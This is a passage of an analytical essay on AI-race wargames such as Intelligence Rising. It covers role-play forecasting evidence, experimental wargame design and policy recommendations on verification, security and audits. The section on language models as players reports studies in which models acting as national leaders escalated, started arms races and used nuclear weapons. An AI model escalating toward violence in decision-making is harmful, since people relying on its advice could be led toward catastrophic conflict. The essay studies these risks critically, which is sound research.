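A better study would begin with one narrow question, such as whether teams would delay deployment if they could win by waiting. The designers could prepare two versions of the game that differed only in their victory conditions. The first would keep the present conditions, and in the second, all the parties to a treaty would win if they kept it and eventually deployed safe RTAI together. The designers would randomly assign groups of players to a version, as researchers already do in experimental wargames, and have every facilitator run both.

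Both versions would have the same opening situation and the same odds for common events. A written table could cover theft, nationalisation and military strikes, including how much safety research a strike destroys. Players would still try things the table didn't cover, and for these Epstein describes a method that the wargame designer Mouat uses. Everyone present estimates the odds separately, all reveal their estimates at once, and the median is used. The facilitator also records the spread of the estimates, although in Epstein's own test with AI judges a wide spread did not predict which rulings were fragile.

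Each ruling would go into a log with the action, the odds, the reason and the dice roll. Before the first game, the researchers would define the events they were looking for. For example, they could count it as a delay when a team able to deploy RTAI leaves it unused for a full turn and gives safety as its reason. Two outside coders, who knew neither the hypothesis nor the players, would then read the logs separately and mark each event. If they often disagreed about a type of event, its definition would need more work. With names removed, the logs could go into a public archive like the one the Hoover Institution is building, so that anyone could recount the results. Epstein also suggests stating how many rulings each conclusion depends on, which would take little effort in any such study.

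The main obstacle is the number of games needed. If the new victory condition raised the rate of delay from 10 to 50 per cent, the researchers would need about 20 games of each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. Together, that is nearly as many games as the 43 in the existing study. Detecting an increase from 5 to 25 per cent would take about 49 games of each version, or more than 400 hours of play. The existing 43 games took almost 200 hours over four years.

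A shorter format would make this practical. Players could start at the last turn with a briefing on the earlier turns, and decide within an hour whether to deploy. They would lack the grudges and loyalties that build up over an afternoon, so the researchers would still need to run some full games to check that the short version produced similar results.

The same approach would work for the question about China, with Chinese and Western players taking the same role from the same opening. It would also work for the 2023 policy tree. Randomly assigning groups to play with or without the tree would show whether government teams fail because they lack ideas or time.

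A table of permitted results would make stricter games less likely to produce surprises, which the designers value. Officials and company staff may also speak less freely if a transcript will become public, even without their names. It would make sense to use open games to discover possibilities and save the expensive controlled ones for claims a government might act on, starting with the claim that nationalisation works best.

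## Whether role-play predicts real decisions

Better records would show more exactly what players do in a game, but not whether a president or a chief executive would do the same. The most direct experiments on that question have nothing to do with AI. Between 2002 and 2011, the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong published studies in which students acted out real disputes, and compared the students' decisions with what the people in those disputes had done. (This is the Armstrong whose conditions for role-play the designers of Intelligence Rising borrowed, not the co-author of the mathematical race model.)

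### Students act out real disputes

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes a role-play at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company that wanted to know how its competitors would behave in a new market. Its executives played the competitors' managers. They ignored the result because it was so far from what they believed, but a manager later told Green that it had been right.

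To test this, Green compared three ways of predicting how six real conflicts ended. Everyone received the same description of a conflict and a list of three to six possible decisions. One group, mostly students, picked the decision they thought most likely. Game theorists did the same by email, using what they knew about strategy. Green wrote to 558 of them, and 21 sent forecasts.

Each role-player received one role and took it on before reading about the conflict. The players then negotiated in groups, usually for up to an hour. Each group's decision counted as its forecast. If time ran out, the players recorded what they thought the group would have decided.

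In one of the conflicts, nurses had gone on strike because management offered them a much smaller pay rise than it had given intensive care nurses and junior doctors. Two students played the union, two played management and one played a mediator. Both sides had to accept the mediator if they hadn't agreed within half an hour. Eighteen of the 22 groups matched the real settlement.

Across the six conflicts, role-players were right 64 per cent of the time, game theorists 37 per cent and people using unaided judgement 28 per cent, compared with the 27 per cent expected from guessing.

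Three years later, Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three conflicts and dropped one in which the two sides never met. The combined results, as percentages of correct forecasts, were:

| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government, over financial support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
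| American football players and team owners, over revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker and supermarkets, over a sales scheme | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A telephone company and a takeover target | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers of a steel company, over new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee and her employer, over her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria, over the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
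| Nurses and hospital management, over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play did best in every row of the table. It did better still when Green used the groups' most common decision as the single forecast for each conflict. That forecast was right for seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three when Green used the game theorists' most common answer.

The exception was the case of the Dutch artists, whose government gave in to their demands. Only 4 of 14 role-plays ended that way, although most of the others ended similarly.

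Few people expect this result. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 people, including academics, business school alumni and conflict managers, how accurate each method would be. The median guess was 50 per cent for game theorists and 40 per cent for role-play.

Role-play may predict decisions well because taking a role makes people see the problem as the real party saw it. Green and Armstrong (2011) tested this in *Role Thinking* by asking people to imagine themselves in each role without acting it out. Over nine conflicts, 27 naval postgraduates, whom the researchers counted as experts, were right 31 per cent of the time, and second-year students were right 33 per cent of the time. Guessing would have been right 28 per cent of the time, while groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60 per cent of the time.

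So the gain seems to come from the interaction. A student playing a union negotiator hears an offer, gets annoyed by it, and finds out what her own side will accept. Someone working alone has to imagine both the offer and their reaction to it. This supports using games rather than solitary scenario-writing, at least for disputes like these.

### Objections to the experiments

In commentaries published with Green's 2002 paper, some critics suggested that he had picked conflicts that game theorists find hard. He responded by choosing three new conflicts that resembled problems game theorists had applied their methods to. The game theorists' score rose from 26 per cent on the earlier five conflicts to 39 per cent on the new three, but role-players scored 63 per cent on the same three.

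Gary Bolton challenged Green's test of game theory and argued that designing a role-play requires some game theory, according to the blog post *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016). Part of his criticism is hard to dispute, because Green asked game theorists for their opinions and, as Green later acknowledged, there is no evidence that any of them built a formal model. The experiments therefore don't show that game theory fails. But anyone deciding whether to trust a role-play mainly needs to know whether it predicts decisions better than ordinary judgement, and that comparison doesn't depend on what the game theorists did.

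Bolton's point about design applies more strongly to simulations of an AI race than to simulations of a strike. A strike game obviously needs a union and a management, but the designers of a race game have to decide whether the public, Taiwan or the AI itself gets a player, and each choice changes what can happen in the game.

Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, replied that none of the criticisms threatened his conclusion and invited supporters of game theory to repeat the work. Armstrong (2002) also answered the reviewers, in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, and considered whether participants might have acted to match the experimenters' expectations. He thought people in experiments care more about looking good. That would have helped the game theorists, because Green had told them he would publish their names.

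Armstrong was not a neutral judge, though. He and his colleagues had supplied four of the six conflicts and 119 of the 158 role-play forecasts. With the editor's permission, he had also told Green that the journal would accept the paper if Green reasonably addressed the reviewers' substantive concerns.

He also proposed leaving out the conflict over a drug company's board, because the sides never met and he had already argued that role-play suits conflicts in which people interact. It was the only conflict in which game theorists did better than role-players, by 84 per cent to 76. But he applied the rule after seeing the results, and excluding that conflict lowered the game theorists' average from 37 to 28 per cent.

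A more serious weakness is the list of possible decisions. For six of the eight conflicts, somebody compiled the list after the conflict ended. A person who knows the outcome will almost certainly include it, and may also describe the wrong options more sharply or more vaguely than they would have beforehand. Every method used the same lists, so this doesn't obviously favour role-play, but a forecaster facing an unresolved dispute might leave out the decision that the parties eventually make.

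The more than one hundred role-plays cover only eight disputes. If those eight were a random sample, seven correct group forecasts would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 47 to almost 100 per cent, but Green chose disputes for which he could find good information. The evidence that role-play forecasts better than game theorists is stronger. Role-play did better in all eight disputes, which would happen by luck about one time in 256 if it were no better than the game theorists.

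### From one dispute to a race

The water dispute is the closest of the eight to a race between great powers. In 1975 Syria was filling a reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates, which reduced the flow into Iraq. Both countries massed troops on the border, and Saudi Arabia arranged a meeting between them. In nine of ten student groups, Syria agreed to release more water, as it did in the real dispute.

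This is encouraging, but about half of the people using unaided judgement also foresaw the outcome. Students who always prefer to settle would get such a case right too, but the students in the role-plays didn't always settle. The football dispute ended in a strike that lasted most of the season, and 60 per cent of the role-plays predicted it.

An AGI race differs from all eight disputes in ways that probably make role-play less accurate. Green's players made one decision, while a five-turn game of Intelligence Rising contains 40 policy actions, and later ones depend on earlier ones. If a storyline has five turning points and players get each one right 62 per cent of the time, independently, the chance that they get the whole storyline right is 0.62⁵, or about 9 per cent. Games are better evidence of how people react to a particular situation, such as learning that a rival is about to deploy,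 than of how that situation comes about.

Green's players also worked from accurate descriptions, because he interviewed the people involved in the pay-grade dispute and had them comment on his draft. Nobody can do this for a race that hasn't finished, so players have to accept the designers' guesses about how fast AI improves and how large an advantage it gives. If those guesses are wrong, even faithful role-playing will produce the wrong decisions.

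Green could count correct forecasts because the eight disputes he studied were over, but the race to AGI has no precedent against which to check forecasts. Analogies might help a little. Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003), reported that experts who systematically compared a dispute with similar past ones were right 45 per cent of the time, better than experts using unaided judgement but worse than student role-players. The nuclear arms race is an obvious analogy for AGI, but it did not begin with private companies trying to build the first atomic bomb and sell access to it.

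A game can be useful even if it doesn't predict the most likely outcome. Armstrong describes a negotiation over journal royalties between the International Institute of Forecasters and the publisher Wiley. Unaided judgement put the chance that the contract would be cancelled at 12 per cent, and role-play put it at 42 per cent. Both methods favoured an agreement, but the parties cancelled. Someone who had seen the role-plays would still have had a much better reason to prepare for a cancellation. The attacks by runners-up in Intelligence Rising may likewise be worth taking seriously, even if they aren't the most likely outcome.

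Researchers could also test role-play on parts of the race that finish within months. For example, before the next meeting between American and Chinese officials, they could write down four or five possible results, have several groups act out the meeting, and later compare the groups' results with the real one. They could do the same when a company is deciding whether to admit a particular auditor. With one role-play per decision, about 18 decisions would give an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a method that is right 62 per cent of the time from one that is right 31 per cent of the time. Success would show that role-play works for AI politics as it is now, but conditions in the last turn of a game are quite different.

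### Wargames as experiments

Scholars of international relations can't observe nuclear war either. *Next-generation wargames* (Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues, 2018) proposed treating wargames more like laboratory experiments. Traditional games bring together a few specialists, and the organisers seldom repeat them under the same conditions. Reddie and colleagues wanted simpler online games that many people could play, with one feature changed at a time. They built one called SIGNAL, in which three players lead fictional countries and the researchers vary which nuclear weapons each country has.

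*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a crisis game with 580 players that varied whether a team could hack its opponent's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable. Teams that could hack the other side were the greater danger, because confidence in the hack encouraged them to attack the opponent's nuclear forces. Teams that feared losing control of their own weapons rarely used them early.

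This result is relevant to the AI games, in which cyber power often upset the balance near the end. It suggests studying what happens to a bloc that has a cyber advantage separately from what happens to a bloc that fears one. The 43 games can't be used to separate these effects because both conditions changed at once.

Random assignment and repetition show how a change to a game affects players, but not whether it would affect real leaders the same way. A comparison between two versions of a game may still apply to leaders even if the absolute numbers don't. Suppose secrecy raises the rate of attack among players from 20 to 40 per cent, and real leaders attack a quarter as often in both cases. Secrecy would then raise the leaders' rate from 5 to 10 per cent, so the game would exaggerate the danger of war but correctly show that secrecy doubles it. This would not hold if leaders responded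 to secrecy differently, for example by spending more on spies.

Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, recommend using games to develop and test theories about rare events and subjects on which other evidence is hard to get. Different designs suit these two purposes. A detailed game with free moves shows how people reason when they argue with each other, but it is harder to tell what caused a result than in a simpler game. Intelligence Rising is clearly one of the more detailed games.

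### Experts, students and the absence of real stakes

All these games depend on people who aren't presidents being able to play presidents convincingly, and Green's results suggest that they can. His role-players were mostly students, recruited because they were available. Game theorists with more experience were no more accurate than those with less, and the naval postgraduates who imagined themselves in the roles did no better than undergraduates.

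Green also ran the nurses' dispute with two groups of people who had relevant experience, including union negotiators, managers and professional mediators. Neither group had reached an agreement after an hour and a half, while students typically took between 45 minutes and an hour. When he asked the experienced players what would have happened next, both groups chose the real settlement. Two groups are too few to prove it, but this suggests that professionals may bargain longer than students and reach the same outcome. In a game with half-hour turns, they might run out of time to agree on a treaty they would otherwise have reached.

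Research on political elites supports the same conclusion. In *Re-assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, Kertzer (2022) combined 162 comparisons from experiments run on both elites and the general public. He concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. However, most of these experiments were surveys, in which respondents don't have to confront a rival in person.

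Players' expertise may matter more in a simulation of an AGI race than in one of a strike. Students know roughly what a pay rise is worth, but they don't know what a laboratory could do with stolen model weights. A group without technical players may therefore overlook moves that a real company would consider at once.

Whoever the players are, they go home afterwards. This could make them more reckless than real leaders:

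- Nobody dies if they start a war.
- Some want to see what the dramatic option does.
- They don't have to live with the other side for another ten years.

The lack of real stakes could also make players more cautious than real leaders. A real president may fear losing office or looking weak, and a real chief executive may have promised investors a product by spring. Players feel these pressures only if they imagine them. They also may not want their colleagues in the room to remember them as the person who used nuclear weapons. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, examined records of Cold War wargames played by American officials and other strategists, and found a good deal of reluctance to use nuclear weapons even in these games.

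The drug company that Armstrong wanted to leave out made Panalba, a dangerous antibiotic, and had fought to keep selling it. People playing the company's directors made the same choice in 76 per cent of 83 role-plays, with no money of their own at stake. Only 34 per cent of people judging from outside predicted that choice. Apparently, a role alone can lead people to accept risks to others that outsiders don't expect. That makes it more plausible that teams in Intelligence Rising refused to delay deployment for reasons that would also affect a real company, and not just because the game was fun.

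But Panalba's directors weren't risking their own lives, and no experiment has put people in the position of a company that believes its system might kill everyone, including its own staff. It is unclear even which way the lack of real stakes biases the final decision.

### Language models as players

Games with human players are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use language models as players. Researchers can then run the same crisis hundreds of times, change one rule and run it again.

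*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) provides the most useful comparison between language models and people. In the study, 214 national security experts worked in teams to respond to a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and OpenAI's language models simulated the same teams. Overall, the models chose much the same actions as the experts, but they differed significantly on particular actions and could be more aggressive. The results also depended on which model was used and whether it decided for the team directly or first wrote out a discussion among the team's members.

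Those discussions were poor because the simulated players agreed far too readily. Telling a model that its players were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to what it chose. This suggests that models may simulate an AI race badly, since so much in a race depends on whether the president is worried or a company's staff rebel. And if role-play helps because people argue, as Green and Armstrong's results suggest, a model that writes polite agreement loses that benefit.

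Other experiments have had models play against each other. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in simulations with eight fictional countries. All five escalated, often in ways that were hard to predict, and tended to start arms races. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

Those models are old by now, but newer ones also escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model ever chose to give in, however badly it was losing. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated much further in games with a known deadline.

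That last result should interest anyone who runs games with human players, because the endgame of Intelligence Rising also has a deadline. An organiser could hide the number of turns from half of the groups and see whether fewer of those groups rush to deploy.

Machine players can supply the repetitions that human games lack, but those repetitions only show how the machines behave. Suppose people would escalate in 30 per cent of games and a model does so in 60. Running the model more times would give a more precise estimate of its own rate, but would not close the gap between that rate and the human one. Using several models helps less than it seems to, because developers train them on much the same text, including many stories about wars and AI races.

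Games played by machines are more useful for testing the game itself. If raising the chance of a successful theft from one in three to one in two reverses the usual ending in a thousand machine games, the designers know to examine that rule before they invite forty officials to play. They can then use their few sessions with people to test the versions where the machines' results changed most.

Green's method could show fairly easily whether models predict real decisions. Researchers would need to give students and models the same roles and the same list of outcomes, written in advance. They would also need to use conflicts that were still unresolved when the models' training data stopped, because a model may have read how older disputes ended.

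## The policy lessons drawn from the games and how well they are supported

Gruetzemacher and colleagues end their study with recommendations for governments and companies, and make several others earlier in it. People worried about advanced AI were already recommending most of these measures before the first game was played, so a recommendation can be sensible even if the games add little to the case for it. The table therefore grades the support from the games separately from the support from other sources.

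| Recommendation | Support from the games | Support from elsewhere | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate early on safety | Weak to moderate: a handful of games | Moderate: game theory | Rivals may not want to |
| Back agreements with verification | Moderate: parties often cheated, but the scoring may have encouraged it | Strong in principle | Some of the methods don't exist yet |
| Secure model weights and research secrets | Moderate: theft was common | Moderate: known weaknesses at real companies | A rival that can't steal may attack |
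| Give governments technical staff and a right to information | Strong: several teams' exercises agree | Strong | Governments may misuse what they learn |
| Regulate before harm is proven | Weak: the rules build in the delay | Moderate, depending on the cost of the rule | Early rules may miss the real danger |
| Prepare legal options for nationalisation | Weak for taking companies over, moderate for planning | Little | A reckless leader could use them |
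| Change incentives instead of only informing | Moderate: informed players still deployed | Moderate: a model and a role-play experiment | It doesn't say which incentives |

RAND's reports mostly list what participants wished the government had prepared. Girven describes the aim as preparedness, not prediction. The participants' wishes show that they noticed gaps during a simulated crisis, but not that filling those gaps would have changed the outcome.

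### Cooperation between rivals

Good endings in Intelligence Rising almost always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete. Gruetzemacher and colleagues therefore want states and companies to prioritize joint work on safety, starting by agreeing on which extreme risks they share. There is little evidence for starting early, because teams cooperated early in only a few games, and those players may already have been unusually cooperative.

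Game theory gives these policy lessons a little support. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever its rival does. Cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but if the game is played only once, both sides choose sabotage. Later versions of the model add repeated rounds, destabilising "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes.

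Repeated rounds can make cooperation worthwhile, but only while both sides expect the race to go on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side earns 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage, and that a side that sabotages a cooperative rival earns 5. After any betrayal, both sabotage for the rest of the race. If *w* is the chance of another round, lasting cooperation is worth 3/(1 − *w*) and a betrayal now is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation is at least as good when *w* is 0.5 or more. Early in a race, when a breakthrough next year seems unlikely, *w* might be 0.9. Near the end it might be 0.3, and then neither side has a reason to cooperate. If both sides know exactly which round is the last, even early cooperation can break down, because each expects a betrayal at the end and wants to betray first.

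A government may still face a rival that doesn't want to cooperate. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, warns policymakers against both unmanaged competition and "unrealistic cooperation", and expects that they will have to live with the tension between rivalry and coordination. The warning is fair for a grand bargain but doesn't rule out smaller steps. Participants in the Robot Insurgency exercises wanted a back channel to Beijing and, as Smith and colleagues report, a diplomatic plan that officials could use within days, because they saw no time to set up cooperation during the crisis. A government that prepares both gives up hardly any of its lead if the other side never uses them.

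According to Shamir and colleagues, officials in the European exercises also debated whether to keep intelligence about the attacks within a small group of trusted states or share it widely, even with possible adversaries. Sharing it widely protects more networks but also reveals to a hostile state which defences failed. Governments could decide in advance which technical details they would share with everyone and which only with allies.

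Gruetzemacher and colleagues see joint projects as only a starting point, and for extreme risks they want binding agreements with robust technical verification. In the few games that had an agreement to slow down or build RTAI jointly, parties often cheated, though the game's implicitly zero-sum design may have encouraged this. But the case for verification hardly depends on how often players cheated, because a government that can't check its rival's compliance has little reason to risk its own security on a promise.

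A demand for perfect verification could also prevent any agreement, because inspectors can't easily tell what chips are computing, even though they can count them. Negotiators can avoid this by first promising only what inspectors can check now, such as declaring all large data centres, and adding stricter limits when better methods exist. But the treaty may then cover the most dangerous activities last.

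Companies face a simpler version of the problem. Gruetzemacher and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each published a different framework for managing severe risks, with little visible progress towards a common one. The White House accord of September 2026 set no single testing method, so it left this largely unsolved.

### Security for weights and research

Thefts in the games often ruined plans that had worked until the last turn, and the victims seldom expected them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that no cyberattack has yet shocked the world as the Soviet satellite Sputnik did in 1957. If the first such shock is the theft of a nearly finished RTAI system, they expect the victim to have little chance of catching up.

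The games can't show how likely a theft is, but there is other evidence of the risk. Outside evaluators found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in the autumn of 2026, and the company's own agents found more.

A company may also spend too little on security because it doesn't bear the whole loss from a theft. Suppose a security programme costs 5 and lowers the chance of a theft by 20 percentage points. If the theft would cost the company 20, the programme is worth only 4 to the company, so it won't pay for it. If the theft would cost the whole country 100, the programme is worth 20 to the country. A government would then have good reason to require the programme or share its cost.

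Better security could provoke an attack, because a runner-up that can't steal the leader's work may decide to bomb its data centre instead. The games don't show how often players switched from theft to attack for this reason. But theft is also dangerous, because it adds another team that may deploy and removes the lead that would let the first team slow down for safety. On balance, better security therefore seems worthwhile, preferably with some assurance to the runner-up about what will happen if it loses.

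### Technical staff, audits and a right to information

Governments depended on companies for information in Intelligence Rising, in RAND's American exercises and in the European ones. This is the best-supported pattern in the games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want transparency rules, even if companies have to disclose only to officials, and they welcome government AI offices and safety institutes with technical staff. Both positions follow fairly directly from the pattern. CNAS (2025), which did not use a game, similarly found that expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government was trying to catch up.

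Independent government staff could give officials better evidence of a model's safety than its developer's assurance. Suppose officials think a model has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and its developer calls every safe model safe, but also 90 per cent of unsafe ones. The developer's assurance then raises the officials' estimate only to about 82 per cent. A pass from a government tester who passes every safe model and only 30 per cent of unsafe ones would raise it from 80 to about 93 per cent. The government needs people who can run such a test and enough access to run it properly, but it doesn't need to be able to build the model.

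The critics' best point is that officials might use the information badly. A government that learns how close its company is to RTAI may decide to speed it up, and a central file of every laboratory's secrets would attract spies. Officials can reduce these dangers, though not eliminate them, by collecting test results and incident reports but leaving weights and algorithms with the companies. In the games, however, governments that lacked this information mostly worked on the wrong problem rather than becoming cautious.

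By late 2026 some of these duties were law. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine these developers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state.

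Europe's regulatory powers come closest to what the facilitators want, because they combine a right to information with a public body that can examine a model. The White House accord is weaker because its audit reports go to the company's own board.

Governments without such powers can still bargain. Shamir and colleagues' participants saw public funding and government purchasing as ways to get more information from developers. Ideally, governments would write this requirement into the contract before paying, since a company may have no obligation to answer questions first asked after a crisis has begun.

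#### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to admit permanent outside evaluators, but these pledges are not legally binding. In Intelligence Rising, such evaluators would have made it harder for a company to sign a treaty and then secretly continue its research.

An annual audit can miss a short project. If a forbidden project lasts four months and the auditor visits on one random day in the year, the visit falls during the project only a third of the time. A company that knows the date can schedule the project around it. Embedded evaluators are there all year, but their presence alone isn't enough. If they have a 10 per cent chance of noticing the project in any given month, they catch it within four months about 34 per cent of the time, hardly better than an annual auditor who always notices a project that is running during the visit. So the pledges are much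 more useful if evaluators can read internal messages and see what every large block of computing power is doing.

Evaluators who work inside a company for years may come to share its outlook, and they may keep quiet if the company can withdraw their access. Rotating them and having someone other than the company pay them would help. They would also need a right to warn the government directly, because a company in the last stage of a race could otherwise deploy despite their concerns.

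### Rules before proof of harm

The games are poor evidence for the recommendation that governments consider strict regulation before there is scientific consensus or compelling evidence of harm. Government players were usually one problem behind the companies, but the designers had built this delay into the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would also consider extending strict regulation to AI hardware makers and states' own AI research.

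Their better evidence for regulating early is historical. By their account, cars had been regulated for roughly a century before death rates from crashes began to level off, and social media went without regulation for more than a decade. But people now wish governments had regulated both sooner, and a fair test would also include technologies that early rules held back for no good reason. Car safety rules also improved because engineers could study thousands of crashes. Nobody will be able to study thousands of failed RTAI deployments, which is a reason both to act earlier and to doubt that the first rules will be right.

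A government should require stronger evidence of harm before adopting a more burdensome rule. Suppose a rule would halve a loss of 100. If the rule itself causes a loss of 2, it is worth having when the chance of the larger loss is above 4 per cent. If it causes a loss of 30, that chance has to be above 60 per cent. A duty to report incidents is probably closer to the first case and a long halt to research closer to the second, so "regulate before harm is proven" is good advice for incident reporting but much more debatable for a research halt.

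Governments can also pass a rule now that takes effect only if a specified condition is met. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an essay on the blog Noahpinion, responds to AI company employees who had asked governments to slow the most advanced development. It proposes specifying when automated AI research would be likely to pose severe risks, then giving companies incentives to respond once they cross that threshold. The essay also warns that if governments do nothing, a public backlash may produce badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

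The officials in the European exercises also wanted agreed thresholds. A company can get around a threshold by staying just below it or by measuring its model in a flattering way. Thresholds work best when someone other than the developer measures the model.

### A legal plan for nationalisation

The claim that nationalisation solves coordination problems best is among the weakest in the study, but the recommendation is more modest. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that regulation may not be enough, and that governments should examine more extreme steps early so that they don't have to take them in a hurry. In the United States, this might mean using the Defense Production Act or passing a new law. The researchers want any plan for such steps to address the companies' concerns, include "ample safeguards", and be ready for the executive to use at very short notice.

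The safeguards conflict with the short notice, because a power that a careful president can use within a day is also available to a president who wants to win the race or punish a company. The law could also change behaviour long before anyone uses it. A company that expects a takeover when it nears RTAI has a reason to hide how close it is, and a rival state may see the law as preparation for a government-run race.

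These are good objections to giving the government unlimited power. They are weaker against a law that states what must have happened before the government can act, ends the power after a few months unless Congress renews it, and at first allows the government only to stop deployment and secure the weights. Legislators are more likely to insist on such terms before a crisis than during one. This is the best argument for planning early, and it holds whether or not nationalisation is a good idea.

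### Incentives

Many players knew about AI safety and argued for it, yet no team delayed deployment over it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that providing information and lobbying aren't enough, and that reformers should look for whatever influences the most powerful actors and try to change it. In the games, awareness didn't overcome the incentive to deploy, even among players who cared about safety. But the rules gave players that incentive, so the result can't show what real companies would do.

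Teams in the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman understand the danger and still cut back on safety. Most people who played the directors in the Panalba role-plays kept selling a dangerous drug.

The advice to "change the incentives" is more useful when applied to a particular decision, such as whether to deploy in the last turn. Whether a team gains by deploying then depends on how much it would mind a future run by its rivals. Anything that makes losing more bearable, such as a believable guarantee of autonomy or a share of the winner's profits, could persuade it to wait. Large fines for an unsafe deployment would do less, because a company that expects either to control the future or to be destroyed won't worry much about a fine.

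Cibralic and colleagues include market and network mechanisms among the ways businesses and civil society can encourage safety. For instance, an insurer might charge more to cover a poorly tested system, or a large customer might refuse to buy it. These pressures have more force earlier in the race. They probably work best on companies that still need customers and investors, and companies may no longer need either near the end.

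### Changing the players

If information alone rarely changes behaviour, a game that aims to raise awareness needs some other effect as well. In 2019, Avin and colleagues hoped that role-play would educate people and also promote shared visions of beneficial AI, which would let the games influence policy even if nobody adopted the study's recommendations.

The facilitators report that the games can change players' beliefs substantially, which they hadn't taken for granted at the start. Their impression is that a few hours of play made it easier to discuss transformative AI in professional settings where the subject might otherwise seem too speculative. Players who arrived confident about how AI would develop became less sure. Many also learned that other teams could defeat a well-meant plan, and came to see why an actor they disliked might behave as it did. Afterwards, they considered computer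 security and computing power more important.

In most games, the players' conversation moved from privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms to catastrophic risks. Part of this shift must come from the technology tree, since the more dangerous systems become available later. The shift also doesn't show that players continued to rank the risks differently after the game.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that these are impressions from talking to players during and just after games. The people who formed these impressions had designed the game and were sometimes paid to run it. Most groups also included people who already knew the subject, and the facilitators noticed that players' prior knowledge grew over the years, so players would have had less to learn from the game.

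The designers planned to measure the game's effects on players, but no results appear to be public. CSER describes surveys before and after play, observation during the game and assessments by the facilitator, and says that publications based on them will appear shortly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention separate research, still under way when they wrote, that uses surveys and interviews to assess the game's influence on players.

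A useful evaluation would be much cheaper than an experiment on how games end. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers either to play or to read a briefing with the same facts, then question everyone before, just after and six months later. They would need about 64 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a moderate effect (half a standard deviation). Because players in the same game influence each other, they might need around 120 players, or twelve games of ten, compared with the 43 games the designers ran in four years.

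Such a study would also have to check whether people's beliefs had become more accurate. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, China has always stolen an American model before play begins, so a participant might come away more worried about theft without having seen any new evidence that it is likely.

RAND's exercises have an advantage in reaching government officials. Serving officials from the US departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce, among others, took part in the Robot Insurgency runs, while the client list for the 43 games of Intelligence Rising has no category for governments. But RAND's report on those runs records what participants said during the exercises and doesn't track what they did in their jobs afterwards.

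### Do the games teach people to race?

A game about an AI race could persuade officials that they are in one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that powerful actors will be tempted to see AI as a race and neglect shared threats. Yet their first recommendation repeats Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world, and adds that extreme measures are difficult to rule out when the stakes seem so high. They also advise treating AI and its hardware as similar in importance to national security, though they say elsewhere that governments needn't describe it that way.

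The belief that China is racing matters because acting on it can make it true. Suppose an official would support racing if she thought the chance that China was racing was above 60 per cent. She starts at 50 per cent, then plays a game in which the Chinese team races, and raises her estimate to 65. She now advises speeding up. Officials in Beijing see her country speed up and raise their own estimates that it is racing, although neither side has learned anything about the other's original plans. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercises, Predd and colleagues found that participants who believed in a first-mover advantage gave more serious consideration to options that could destabilise relations with China.

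Intelligence Rising may encourage this belief because its scoring lets a team win by getting far enough ahead. But it also lets players experience how badly races tend to go. A player who saw her own side's attack ruin the last turn might leave more interested in a treaty, and one who played the Chinese president might find Beijing's fears easier to understand.

The three facilitators have had the most exposure to the games, with 15 to 20 each, and they became more worried about war and more willing to accept a Chinese victory. But they are researchers who chose to spend years on the risks of AI, and an official whose job is to keep America ahead could draw the opposite lesson from the same game.

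Exercises could score teams on goals other than winning the race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes two such goals for the United States, which are to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course development takes, and to keep its long-term options open. The strategy doesn't aim to win the race or to slow it. CNAS also points out that AGI might arrive gradually or at a moment no one can observe, in which case there may be no point at which one government wins the race.

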